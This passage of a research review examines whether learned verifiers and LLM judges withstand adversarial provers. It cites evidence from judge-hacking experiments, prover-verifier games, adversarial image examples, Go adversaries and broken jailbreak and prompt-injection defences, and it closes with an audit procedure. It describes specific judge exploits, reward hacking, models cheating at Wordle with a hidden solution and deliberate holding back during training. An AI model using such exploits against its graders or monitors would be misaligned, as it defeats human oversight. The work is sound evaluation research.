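They then retrained two judges with 20,000 extra examples, each the opening sentence of a solution with the label "wrong". The smaller one accepted the ten strings only 0.1% of the time on average, although none of the strings was in its training data. This is good evidence that it resists this family of exploits, but little evidence that it would reject longer arguments with real mistakes in them. Newer judges can still be vulnerable. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted the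 lone brace on 84.7% of problems, while the other accepted each of their strings on at most 1.5%.

### The reward gives the adversary no direction

Even an adversary that does write an exploit may learn nothing from it. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and the training algorithm compared each reward with the average of its group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer gets a learning signal of

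√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

If the judge accepts only the exploit out of eight answers to a problem, the exploit gets a signal of about 2.5. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, including the exploit, that signal falls to about 0.35. If the judge accepts all eight or none, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

On hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, a planted pattern took hold in 12 of 21 runs. On easy problems, none took hold in 12 runs, even though some patterns had several times the lowest exposure at which one took hold on hard problems. An exploit spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers, and it has little such advantage when the policy usually solves the problem.

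A sneaky prover has a different difficulty because it gets no reward for correct answers. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, and has rejected every wrong answer so far, the prover can't tell which one came closest to being accepted. Graded scores, like those in Kirchner and colleagues' game, do provide that information. Attackers who instead follow a verifier's internal gradients can also miss exploits, because some defences have obfuscated gradients, which point in useless directions while the exploits remain.

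An auditor can check how often all the attempts on a problem earned the same reward. If they usually did, the adversary learned nothing from most of its training, so a large number of failed steps is weak evidence that the verifier is sound.

### Training stops too soon

Lyu and colleagues also built a judge that accepts any answer not written in the box the policy normally uses for its final answer. The flaw is very crude, yet the policy didn't exploit it until step 150. An experimenter who stopped at step 100 would have reported that the judge had resisted training.

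For less artificial flaws, the best evidence on timing comes from Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang trained two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. The only reward was the score of a frozen judge that saw the solution but no reference answer. Wang counted a judge as fooled once its false-acceptance rate had risen halfway from its starting value to 100%. With the smaller policy, five of the judges did as follows:

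| Judge | Steps until fooled, by run | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18, 21 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27, 23, 21, 34 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 119, and three runs never | 16% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 26, 25, 22, 26 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56, 40, 48, 34 | 28% | 76% |

Across four runs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge came to accept 47% of wrong answers, about three times its starting rate but still below the halfway mark of 58%. In three of those runs, which stopped after 150 or 250 steps, the judge was never "fooled", and someone with only one of them might have reported that it was robust. Whether an attack "failed" here depends on the threshold, the random seed and the stopping time.

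The policies learned to exploit these judges much faster than the one with the lone brace because they were already making mistakes that the judges accepted, so they didn't have to find an exploit by chance. At the start of training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted roughly 13 wrong answers from the smaller policy in each step of 64.

A larger lead in ability over the policy did not help a judge hold out longer in either of the two pairs of runs that Wang had chosen in advance to test this. In one pair, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. How deeply training fooled a judge depended more on how well the judge could already tell correct answers from wrong ones. Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between this skill and the final depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Twelve combinations are too few to formally separate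 the effect of skill from that of the lead, and only one judge was smaller than its policy. Still, the result gives some support to people who cite a long failed attack, because a judge that holds out longer may be better, even when the adversary is weak. Size alone is a poor guide, since the OLMo and Llama judges did much worse than the Qwen judge of similar size.

Stopping an adversary at its first success can also hide exploits. Kirchner and colleagues ended a round once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, so the verifier learned only from what the prover had found by then. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, Lyu and colleagues saw a second pattern become dominant 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more readily than the first.

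### A penalty holds the adversary back

Many experimenters penalise a policy for drifting away from its starting behaviour, which keeps its text readable. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed, and multiply it by a coefficient β. The best possible policy under such a penalty writes each answer z with a probability proportional to

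(starting probability of z) × exp(reward of z / β).

Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the starting policy writes the exploit once in a million samples. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, a perfectly trained adversary would use the exploit 99.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would use it about 2% of the time. An experimenter who requires most of the adversary's outputs to be both wrong and convincing would record the second case as a failure, even though training had found the best policy the penalty allows.

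Wang used no penalty but recorded how far the policies moved. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge's acceptance rate had risen 30% of the way to 100%, the smaller policy's divergence was between 5.0 and 7.3. At the same point for the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's divergence was between 13.5 and 15.8 in the two runs where it was measured. A penalty that in effect capped divergence at 10 would have allowed the first attack and blocked the second, making the stronger judge look sound.

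If the adversary's success was still rising when training ended, or if runs with different seeds ended differently, the search was probably too short. If the divergence levelled off early while the penalty was active, that suggests the penalty stopped it from growing. In either case, the remedy is a longer run with a smaller penalty or none.

### The verifier recognises the adversary's style

In a prover-verifier game, the adversary can fail even if the verifier never checks the solutions. After the first round of Kirchner and colleagues' game, most of the correct solutions in the verifier's training data come from the helpful role and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky role. Suppose 95% of helpful solutions are correct and 95% of sneaky ones are wrong. A verifier that judged each solution only by which role wrote it would be right 95% of the time.

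This is the "tell" that Anil and colleagues warn about. The prover may change its style during training, but a verifier that learns quickly can adapt to the change. On their first toy task, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for every prover update.

Kirchner and colleagues looked for such tells by training a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. They scored it by area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With the relative-score reward of their main experiment, the AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the gated reward, the two roles remained easy to tell apart in every round, which may be why steps-to-exploit did not rise steadily.

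The gated reward probably separates the roles because it prioritizes being correct or incorrect, so each role quickly develops its own writing style. Kirchner and colleagues hypothesize that style and robustness are linked, but they acknowledge that poorly chosen settings or too few rounds could also explain the weaker result.

Anyone with samples from both roles can easily repeat this test. An AUC near 1 late in training is a warning, while one near 0.5 rules out only cues that a very small model can learn. A more direct test is to change 45 to 36 in the helpful prover's correct solution about Shawna's father and leave every other word alone. If the verifier accepts the edited solution but rejects the sneaky prover's solution with the same answer, it was relying on style.

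### Old exploits come back

Two players can keep beating each other without either improving. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, each player in turn switches to whatever beats the opponent's latest move. If the first player opens with rock, the second plays paper, the first switches to scissors, and the second switches to rock. The first then plays paper, the second scissors, and the first rock again, which restarts the cycle. Every switch wins, but each player would still lose to a move that has already come up.

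A verifier can go through the same cycle. Suppose the sneaky prover first uses wrong multiplications, and the verifier learns to check for them. The prover then switches to misreading quantities. If the verifier now trains only on misread quantities, it may stop checking multiplications and accept 5 × 9 = 36 again. The current prover no longer produces wrong multiplications, so its failures don't reveal that the exploit has returned.

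Mixing solutions from all earlier rounds into the verifier's training data, as Kirchner and colleagues did, helps because the verifier then can't rely on catching only the latest trick. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who has to do well against rock, paper and scissors equally can't rely on a single move, and playing each a third of the time guarantees an even result on average. A verifier can do better than break even because it can check both multiplications and quantities, and with enough capacity it can learn to reject both tricks.

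*DACE* (2026), a study of attackers and defenders in safety training for language models, tested training without replay. The attackers still tried 99.1% of the kinds of attack the experimenters had listed, but attacks from early in training succeeded up to 3.4 times as often as in the full system. When the study kept replay but removed a reward for variety, the defender resisted old attacks about as well as in the full system, but the attackers covered only 34.7% of the listed kinds. So a defender can forget old attacks even when its attackers are varied, and replay alone doesn't keep the attackers varied.

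Not every such sequence is a cycle. In *GPT-Red* (2026), which also trains attackers and defenders together, the attacker finds a strategy, the defender patches it, and the attacker moves on. *GPT-Red* treats this as healthy learning, and its results give some support to that view, since later attackers were generally better than early ones at attacking older models. But attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on another, because the attacker had learned to tailor them to its opponent. Attacks recorded against one defender may therefore be a poor test of the next.

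An auditor can test for cycling by extending Kenton and colleagues' cross-play to every pairing of a saved adversary with a saved verifier. If the final verifier accepts more of the first round's wrong answers than a verifier from the middle of training did, it has lost some of its ability to reject them. This test needs copies saved throughout training, and it covers only exploits that some adversary found.

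### Errors that the adversary cannot or does not write

An adversary trained to give wrong answers may miss the errors it shares with the verifier, because it judges those answers to be correct. Suppose the prover and verifier would both treat November as having 31 days. In its sneaky role, the prover avoids the answer that follows from 31 days, even though the verifier would accept it more readily than any other wrong answer.

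An answer key can correct a shared mistake during training, but only if the prover happens to write that mistake and earns a reward for it. A prover that sees the true answer, like Kim and Lee's sneaky translator, can also discover that the solution it would normally write is wrong, and then defend that solution. If nobody has the true answer and the model that labels the solutions makes the same mistake, the exploit won't be counted.

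A verifier from another model family catches many of the wrong answers that fool the first, but not all of them, because the families share some of these blind spots. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges and gave them to a Llama judge that was not used in training. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge had little effect on the Llama judge. Those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges raised its false-acceptance rate by 7% to 36% of the remaining gap to 100%, although some of the highest figures include correct answers mislabelled as wrong.

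Other exploits may be beyond the adversary's skill. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky prover's solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution got a very low rating, so GPT-4 could still find the flaw. One convincing solution from late in round 3 calculates how many trees would supply five logs a day from 1 November to 28 February, at 75 logs per tree. It counts only 11 days in November and arrives at 17 trees instead of 8. A verifier that learns to reject such solutions has had little training on errors that a careful reader would miss.

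Even a weak policy can make subtler errors by accident. In Wang's experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote a solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. An auditor can check whether the adversary was too weak to produce subtle errors reliably by running the verifier on wrong solutions from people, stronger models and honest failed attempts. If the verifier accepts these much more often than the adversary's own wrong solutions, the adversary poorly represented the errors that matter.

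A capable model might also deliberately hold back to influence how training changes it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility.

### Does an exploit matter if no policy finds it?

Someone who only wants a reward signal for one training run could object that most of this is irrelevant. If the policy never writes a lone brace, a judge that accepts lone braces won't harm the run. Fixing the judge's response to every string anyone can think of would waste effort and might make it worse at recognising correct answers.

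For a single run with a known policy, the objection is largely right, and exposure is a better measure of the danger than the false-acceptance rate. Lyu and colleagues used their first four judges to set a threshold of about two rewards per step, which correctly predicted whether any pattern would take hold in eight of nine runs with three new judges. A developer could run a similar check with a few thousand samples before training. However, the check covers only the patterns on the list, and a larger policy might produce others.

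A verifier that resists an adversary under one set of conditions may also fail under others. With one judge, no pattern took hold in any of three runs that started from a policy without planted patterns, but one did in all three matching runs that started from a policy with them. In the runs with two planted patterns, these made up less than 4% of the fine-tuning data, an amount that could plausibly get in unnoticed from another model's outputs. Harder problems can also make a previously harmless exploit increase the policy's reward. *SimHack* (2026), a study of when reward hacking begins, found that the same starting policy can begin hacking at very different times under different training recipes, and that a higher initial rate of hacking does not always lead to an earlier onset.

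Sometimes a model only has to discover an exploit once to start using it regularly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row. Their memory carried over between games, and they could cheat by using the hidden solution. Three of the five models cheated at least some of the time. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. An exploit that models almost never used in the first game could therefore be very common by the last.

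Exposure changes most when someone other than the policy supplies the answers. Of the 76,800 answers the unseeded policy wrote, five matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if all five had been lone braces and the judge had accepted 63% of them, the exposure would have been about 4 in 100,000. A person who has read about the trick can submit a lone brace every time, which raises the exposure to 63%.

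## How defences that passed their own tests were later broken

A verifier that accepts answers from outsiders has to withstand attackers its builders never met. In neighbouring fields, builders have often attacked their own defence, reported that it held and published it, only for someone else to attack the finished version. The results for image classifiers, Go programs and language-model safeguards give a rough idea of how often a defence that passed its builders' own test was hard to fool.

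### Gradients that lead nowhere

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns pictures to classes such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the classifier gets it wrong. In a common test, the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures the classifier still gets right under attack.

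Attackers usually look for these changes with the gradient. The classifier's loss rises as it becomes less confident in the right class, and the gradient shows, for every colour value at once, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one full step in the harmful direction:

altered picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss),

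where ε is the largest change allowed. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and pulls back any value that has left the allowed range, and it often starts again from several random points.

Both attacks fail if the gradient points the wrong way, even when the picture has a harmful change within range. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers at one leading conference, leaving out those that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which come in three types:

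| Type | Why the gradient misleads | How the attackers got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | The defence contains a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding | Run the defence as usual, but compute the gradient through a smooth approximation of that step |
| Stochastic | The defence changes the picture or the network at random, so one gradient reflects one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
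| Vanishing or exploding | The defence feeds the picture through a very long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up | Rewrite the search in other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain |

With these techniques, Athalye and his co-authors broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. One defence resized and padded each picture at random. It had kept 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack its builders tried, and they had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and his co-authors reduced its accuracy to zero by averaging over the random changes.

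Another defence turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, a step that has no ordinary gradient. Its builders designed an attack for this encoding, trained the network against it and reported 80% robust accuracy, so this case is closer to that of a co-trained adversary. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% and then reduced it to 30% with their own attack. The same kind of training without the encoding gives close to 50%, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool. The score had gone up only because the builders' attack had become weaker.

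They also object to limiting the attacker's computing time. One defence is not more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Steps-to-exploit, the main measure in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, is open to this objection.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe how the same problem arises in training. Developers want a model that does well against the worst possible input, but they can only train and test it against the worst input that some attack finds. The model may then improve its results by making harmful inputs harder for that attack to find. Uesato and colleagues used search methods that need no gradient to reduce the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero.

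A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect. By then, researchers were asking for adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Builders began to run such attacks on their own defences. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got round all thirteen defences they tested. These came from three leading conferences, and their builders had all tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An adversary inside a training loop is automatic, so this conclusion is a reason not to rely on such an adversary as the only test.

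### Learning to resist only the training attack

Adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier at every update and train it on the altered pictures, is the closest precedent for a prover-verifier game. A single-step attack takes much less computation than a multi-step one, so many people tried to train with it, but for years it seemed not to work. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared several versions of this training on small colour photographs and tested every finished network with a 50-step attack from ten random starting points.

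| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step from a random starting point | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| The same, with a slightly longer step (10 instead of 8) | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| The same, with a step twice as long (16) | 86.1% | 0.0% |
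| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The networks with 0% robust accuracy do as well as any on unaltered pictures, so testing on those pictures does not reveal the failures. The training attack does not reveal them either. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that during the collapse, accuracy under the multi-step attack suddenly drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training climbs rapidly. This study and others call the collapse catastrophic overfitting, a name that Wong and his co-authors introduced. Someone who watched only the training adversary would see its success rate fall and conclude that the defence was working.

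If a colour value starts at 100, for example, a full single step always takes it to 92 or 108. The network can learn to be right at 92, 100 and 108 and still be wrong at 104, which the training attack never produces. Wong and colleagues suggest that this gap is one reason why earlier attempts failed. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) adds that the network learns to change its gradient until it no longer gives the attacker a useful direction. This defence arose without being designed, because misleading a weak attack also lowers the training loss. A verifier could likewise learn to reject only the kind of wrong solution that its last sneaky prover writes.

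Small details decided whether an image classifier became robust or collapsed. Wong and colleagues believed that the crucial change was starting from somewhere other than the original picture. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) then reached the same robustness without randomness by shortening the step from 8 to about 7. A developer could hardly have guessed this in advance but could easily measure it. Wong and colleagues rescued some failing runs by regularly testing them with the multi-step attack on a few training pictures and stopping when accuracy collapsed. *SORA* (2026) still lists this collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, as a known limitation of plain single-step training.

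Their results also show that a weak training adversary can produce a fairly robust model, as long as a stronger and different adversary does the testing. The network trained with one step from a random starting point came within about seven points of the one trained with seven steps.

### The defence that held up

Training against a strong multi-step attack has held up against later attacks. It was one of the two defences in the 2018 study that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the attackers could not disprove its builders' claims. Its robust accuracy was 47%. Two years later, Wong and colleagues described it as still robust in practice. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only adversarial training which optimises the attack inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used there.

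So a co-trained adversary can give a roughly correct estimate of robustness. But the classifier still got about half of the pictures wrong under attack, and it gained only limited protection against changes measured in other ways, according to the 2018 study. A verifier with a comparable record would accept many wrong answers, though its developers would know roughly how many.

A strong attack can estimate a network's average robustness well and still miss many individual exploits. For some very small networks, researchers can check what an attack missed. Wong and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then used an exact method from formal verification to find which pictures could be misclassified after a change within a small range. The network they had trained with the multi-step attack classified 99.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy under attack was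 97.7%, and the exact method showed that its robust accuracy was 96.7%. The attack's estimate was off by only one percentage point, but it had fooled the network on about 1.5% of pictures when 2.5% were vulnerable, so it had missed more than a third of the vulnerable pictures.

The attacker also had unusually good conditions. A picture's colour values can change smoothly, the allowed range is small, and following the gradient leads close to the worst change in that range. Reinforcement learning on text has no search method as reliable, and there were exploits that Lyu and colleagues' policy never wrote.

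### Go programs that had only played themselves

KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, improved by playing huge numbers of games against itself, so it always trained against the best adversary its own training could supply. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new program solely to beat it. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

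The adversary won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. KataGo's own style of play had never exposed these weaknesses. The same attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Kenton and colleagues' debates, in which one network plays both sides, could hide the same kind of blind spot.

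In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to repair the flaw: training on hand-built positions showing the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood a freshly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one. This is discouraging for verifiers, because repeated attack and retraining is essentially the loop of a prover-verifier game, and Go should be an easy case, since its rules are exact and nobody disputes who has won.

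### Twelve safeguards for language models

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a language model to help with something harmful. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that the model will read and follow them. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against these threats. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

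Many of the original tests had used a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack program with little computing time. Nasr and colleagues instead revised their attacks repeatedly, based on how the defence responded. In some attacks a model trained by reinforcement learning wrote the text, and in others a search program mutated earlier attempts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. The researchers did not tightly limit computing, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

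Three of the defences trained a model on examples of attacks. For one of these, the attack success rate was 2% on a standard fixed test, but an adaptive search raised it to 96%. The other two failed in all or nearly all attempts. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences with image classifiers trained on weak or precomputed attacks.

Four more defences were filters. These are the most like a verifier, because each is a model that reads a text and either blocks it or lets it through. The attacker received the filter's verdict and confidence score, much as a prover receives the verifier's score in training. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked many ordinary messages.

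Knowledge of the defence helped but was often unnecessary. One defence ran the model a second time with a different task, and treated actions that appeared in both runs as a sign of injected instructions. A search that used no information about this defence got past it 76% of the time, and one that used its design did so 95% of the time. On a subset of cases where the researchers compared the search with human participants, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

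Nasr and colleagues reviewed the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the automatic scoring. The scoring models are also neural networks, so an attacker can exploit them too.

### What the count is worth

Here is the record of the studies that attacked several finished defences:

| Study | Defences attacked | Defences that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, image classifiers, 2018 | 9 | 2 |
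| Tramèr and colleagues, image classifiers, 2020 | 13 | 0 |
| Tseng and colleagues, Go programs, 2024 | 3 | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues, language models, 2025 | 12 | 0 |

The figure of two survivors out of 37 probably understates the share of defences that hold up. Researchers who want to show that testing is poor have a reason to choose defences they expect to break, and a failed attempt to break one is harder to publish. This bias affects the 2018 count least, because that count covers every paper at one conference that met a stated rule. Even there, only two of nine defences held up, and one of the two had claimed no more than 16% accuracy under attack.

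The builders' tests also varied, and some used only a single gradient step or an old list of prompts, which is weaker than anything Kirchner and colleagues tried. A 5% chance that a new verifier is robust is therefore too low a starting estimate. But the thirteen defences of 2020 were still broken after their builders had run adaptive tests, so a careful test by the builders should raise the estimate only a little. I expect that most verifiers tested only against their own adversary have exploits that a determined outsider could find.

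### Attackers that keep learning

Since then, several groups have trained attackers and defenders of language models together, and there is fairly good evidence that this works better than training on a fixed list of attacks. Most of these groups also tested their defenders on attacks from other sources, which most prover-verifier studies have not done.

*GPT-Red* describes the largest effort, in which OpenAI trained an attacker with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. In smaller controlled runs, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust to held-out attacks than defenders trained against a frozen one. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders at once.

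OpenAI then used the attacker's prompt injections to train its model GPT-5.6. How robust the result looks depends on the test:

- On scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time.
- On a fixed set of attacks that people had written for that competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them.
- On the hardest held-out attacks and kinds of task, it resisted between just over 50% and 89%.

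GPT-Red, the attacker in the first test, had also supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. It could query GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had been trained using models only up to GPT-5.5. The result is impressive, especially since GPT-Red found more working attacks than people did in the same scenarios, but no new adversary was trained against the finished model. The second test is a fixed list of the kind that Nasr and colleagues warn about. The third is the most informative about attacks that training did not cover, although OpenAI notes that labelling and scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

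A stronger attacker also seems to produce a stronger defender. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers of 7 and 14 billion parameters. These are the shares of harmful requests that got through on four public tests:

| Test | Before training | With the smaller attacker | With the larger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
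| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The larger attacker helped clearly on two tests but hardly at all on the others. Part of the gain may come from the defender refusing more readily, since its compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 95.6% to 88.8% on one of two tests, which in a verifier would be a loss of completeness. The DAN jailbreaks, which are unlike anything the attacker wrote, still worked about a quarter of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is because their attacker had narrowed to a few ways of framing a request. They also found that if neither side has a head start, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. An adversary's early failure can therefore mean only that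 it never learned to attack well.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present a theorem as well as an experiment. In their game, a refusal earns the defender zero and a harmful response earns it less than zero. The defender can secure zero by refusing everything, so its reward in a Nash equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt drew out a harmful response, the attacker would send that prompt every time and push the defender's reward below zero, so no such prompt exists in equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is enough to guarantee this because the game is zero-sum. In contrast, Anil and colleagues' prover and verifier share an interest in true claims and can get stuck in a useless equilibrium.

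The trained models were far from that equilibrium. After training, two kinds of single-prompt attack still succeeded roughly 10–45% of the time on three Qwen models. An attack spread over a whole conversation, which the training game did not include, succeeded 62–80% of the time, down from 76–88%. Self-play still did better than training on a fixed set of attacks. On WildJailbreak, 37% of harmful requests succeeded against the largest Qwen model after self-play, compared with 51% after training on fixed attacks.

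The experiment most like a prover-verifier game is in *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026). An attacker edits a program so that it still does its job but hides a security weakness, and a reviewer has to say whether the change is clean or vulnerable. Sometimes the attacker has to write a harmless change instead, so the reviewer cannot succeed by recognising the attacker's style. The attacker gets no reward unless the program builds, passes its tests and, if it is supposed to be vulnerable, a real exploit works against it in a sealed environment. An attack therefore counts only if the code is vulnerable and the reviewer misses it.

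Researchers trained four attackers and four reviewers together and measured the reviewers' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on clean changes and on vulnerable ones. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 89% against a frozen copy of the first attackers, but was only 64.8% on four applications not used in training. Reviewers trained against an attacker that never learned scored 60.8% on those applications, so the learning attacker added about four percentage points.

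A report based only on the training adversary would not have shown that drop from 89% to 65%. Pahwa and colleagues do not use the training reward to measure progress, because the reviewer's reward also rises when the attacker stops improving. Even their attackers only chose how to hide a known kind of weakness at a place the researchers had picked, and never looked for a new kind.

### How far the comparison applies to verifiers

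Unlike nearly all these defences, a verifier can reject whatever it cannot follow. An image classifier must name a class for every picture, and a filter must let through ordinary messages from people who have never heard of it. But a helpful prover has learned to write for the verifier, so the verifier can require every step to be spelled out and reject a lone opening brace or an odd phrase while losing few correct answers. This protects it from strange inputs, which account for many of the known exploits, but not from a clearly written solution with an arithmetic error, such as 1,150 divided by 400 equals 3.25.

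For those cases, the verifier has the argument itself to check. A verifier that reads "5 times 9 is 36" can redo the multiplication, whereas nothing in a picture of a cat proves that it is a cat. Pahwa and colleagues could settle whether code was vulnerable by running an exploit. But this advantage depends on how well the verifier checks. A neural network can read a proof and still base its verdict on the proof's tone, and Zhou's judge accepted most wrong answers even when its prompt told it to recompute them.

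Randomness helps only some verifiers. Attackers broke random defences for images by averaging over the random draws to find changes that worked on nearly all of them. Averaging does not help a prover guess a hidden coin toss, as in the test with two networks of dots and lines. A language model that votes eight times on the same solution is closer to the image case, because a prover can look for a false step that the model accepts in most votes.

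The attacker has to be wrong as well as convincing, which helps the verifier less than it may seem and mostly makes attacks harder to score. In school mathematics this requirement is easy to meet, because anyone who knows that the father in a problem is 45 can argue for 36. It is harder to meet when a wrong answer has to pass other tests first, as the attackers' code did. On questions that nobody can answer, the attacker may be unable to determine whether its answer is wrong, but then the auditor cannot count its successes either.

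Text also has no smooth gradient for an attack to follow, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable. This stops the easiest attacks, but reinforcement learning, search and people all broke text defences without gradients. It also leaves auditors without a good test. Image researchers have a standard attack that comes close to the worst case in minutes, so its failure is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack on a verifier.

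Finally, the one defence that held up for images had to handle only small changes to a given picture, whereas a prover can write any text. A developer could restrict the prover by accepting only solutions in a strict format, with each step written so that a program can check it. This would bring the verifier closer to the conditions under which adversarial training has worked.

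## How to attack a finished verifier

A co-trained adversary can miss exploits that others find, so an auditor has to run new attacks on the finished verifier. This procedure is for verifiers of checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, because on other tasks nobody can count the attacker's successes. The order of the eight steps matters because wrong labels or a bug in the attack code can make it look as though the verifier resisted the attack, and the auditor then has to start again.

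### 1. Fix the threat

The auditor first writes down who will send answers to the verifier, what they know about it and what counts as fooling it. For the small verifier of school mathematics, the sender could be one known prover in a single training run, or anyone on the internet. Testing against a single prover takes less work, but the result is weak evidence about an open service, where anyone can submit a known trick.

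Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the model's internals, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final output. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows the whole design, except for small secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as a fresh coin toss for each check. It usually saves time to give the auditors more access than real attackers will have, though real attackers may be unable to exploit some of the flaws the auditors find.

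The auditor also needs an exact rule for "fooled". It should state whether a right answer with wrong working counts, whether a solution that offers both 36 and 45 counts, and how many attempts the attacker gets. If nobody can name a result that would refute the claim of soundness, the threat model is still too vague. The threat model should also stay fixed once the attacks begin. The builders of Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, answered criticism of their tests partly by placing attacks without gradients outside their threat model. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code broke the defence.

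### 2. Secure true labels

An attack succeeds only if the answer is wrong, so the auditor needs correctness labels that the attacker's text cannot influence. For school mathematics, the easiest way to get them is with a program that compares only the final answer to an answer key. Such programs can misjudge answers in unusual formats. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 of their program's judgments by hand and agreed with 195. The other five were correct answers that the program rejected because they were outside the expected box. For code, the auditor can run the submitted program and a trusted one on many of the same inputs and compare the outputs.

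People can judge both the reasoning and the answer, but they cost more, and persuasive writing may fool them too. A panel of language models is cheaper, but the models' judgments are less independent than they seem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading models together amount to only about two independent votes.

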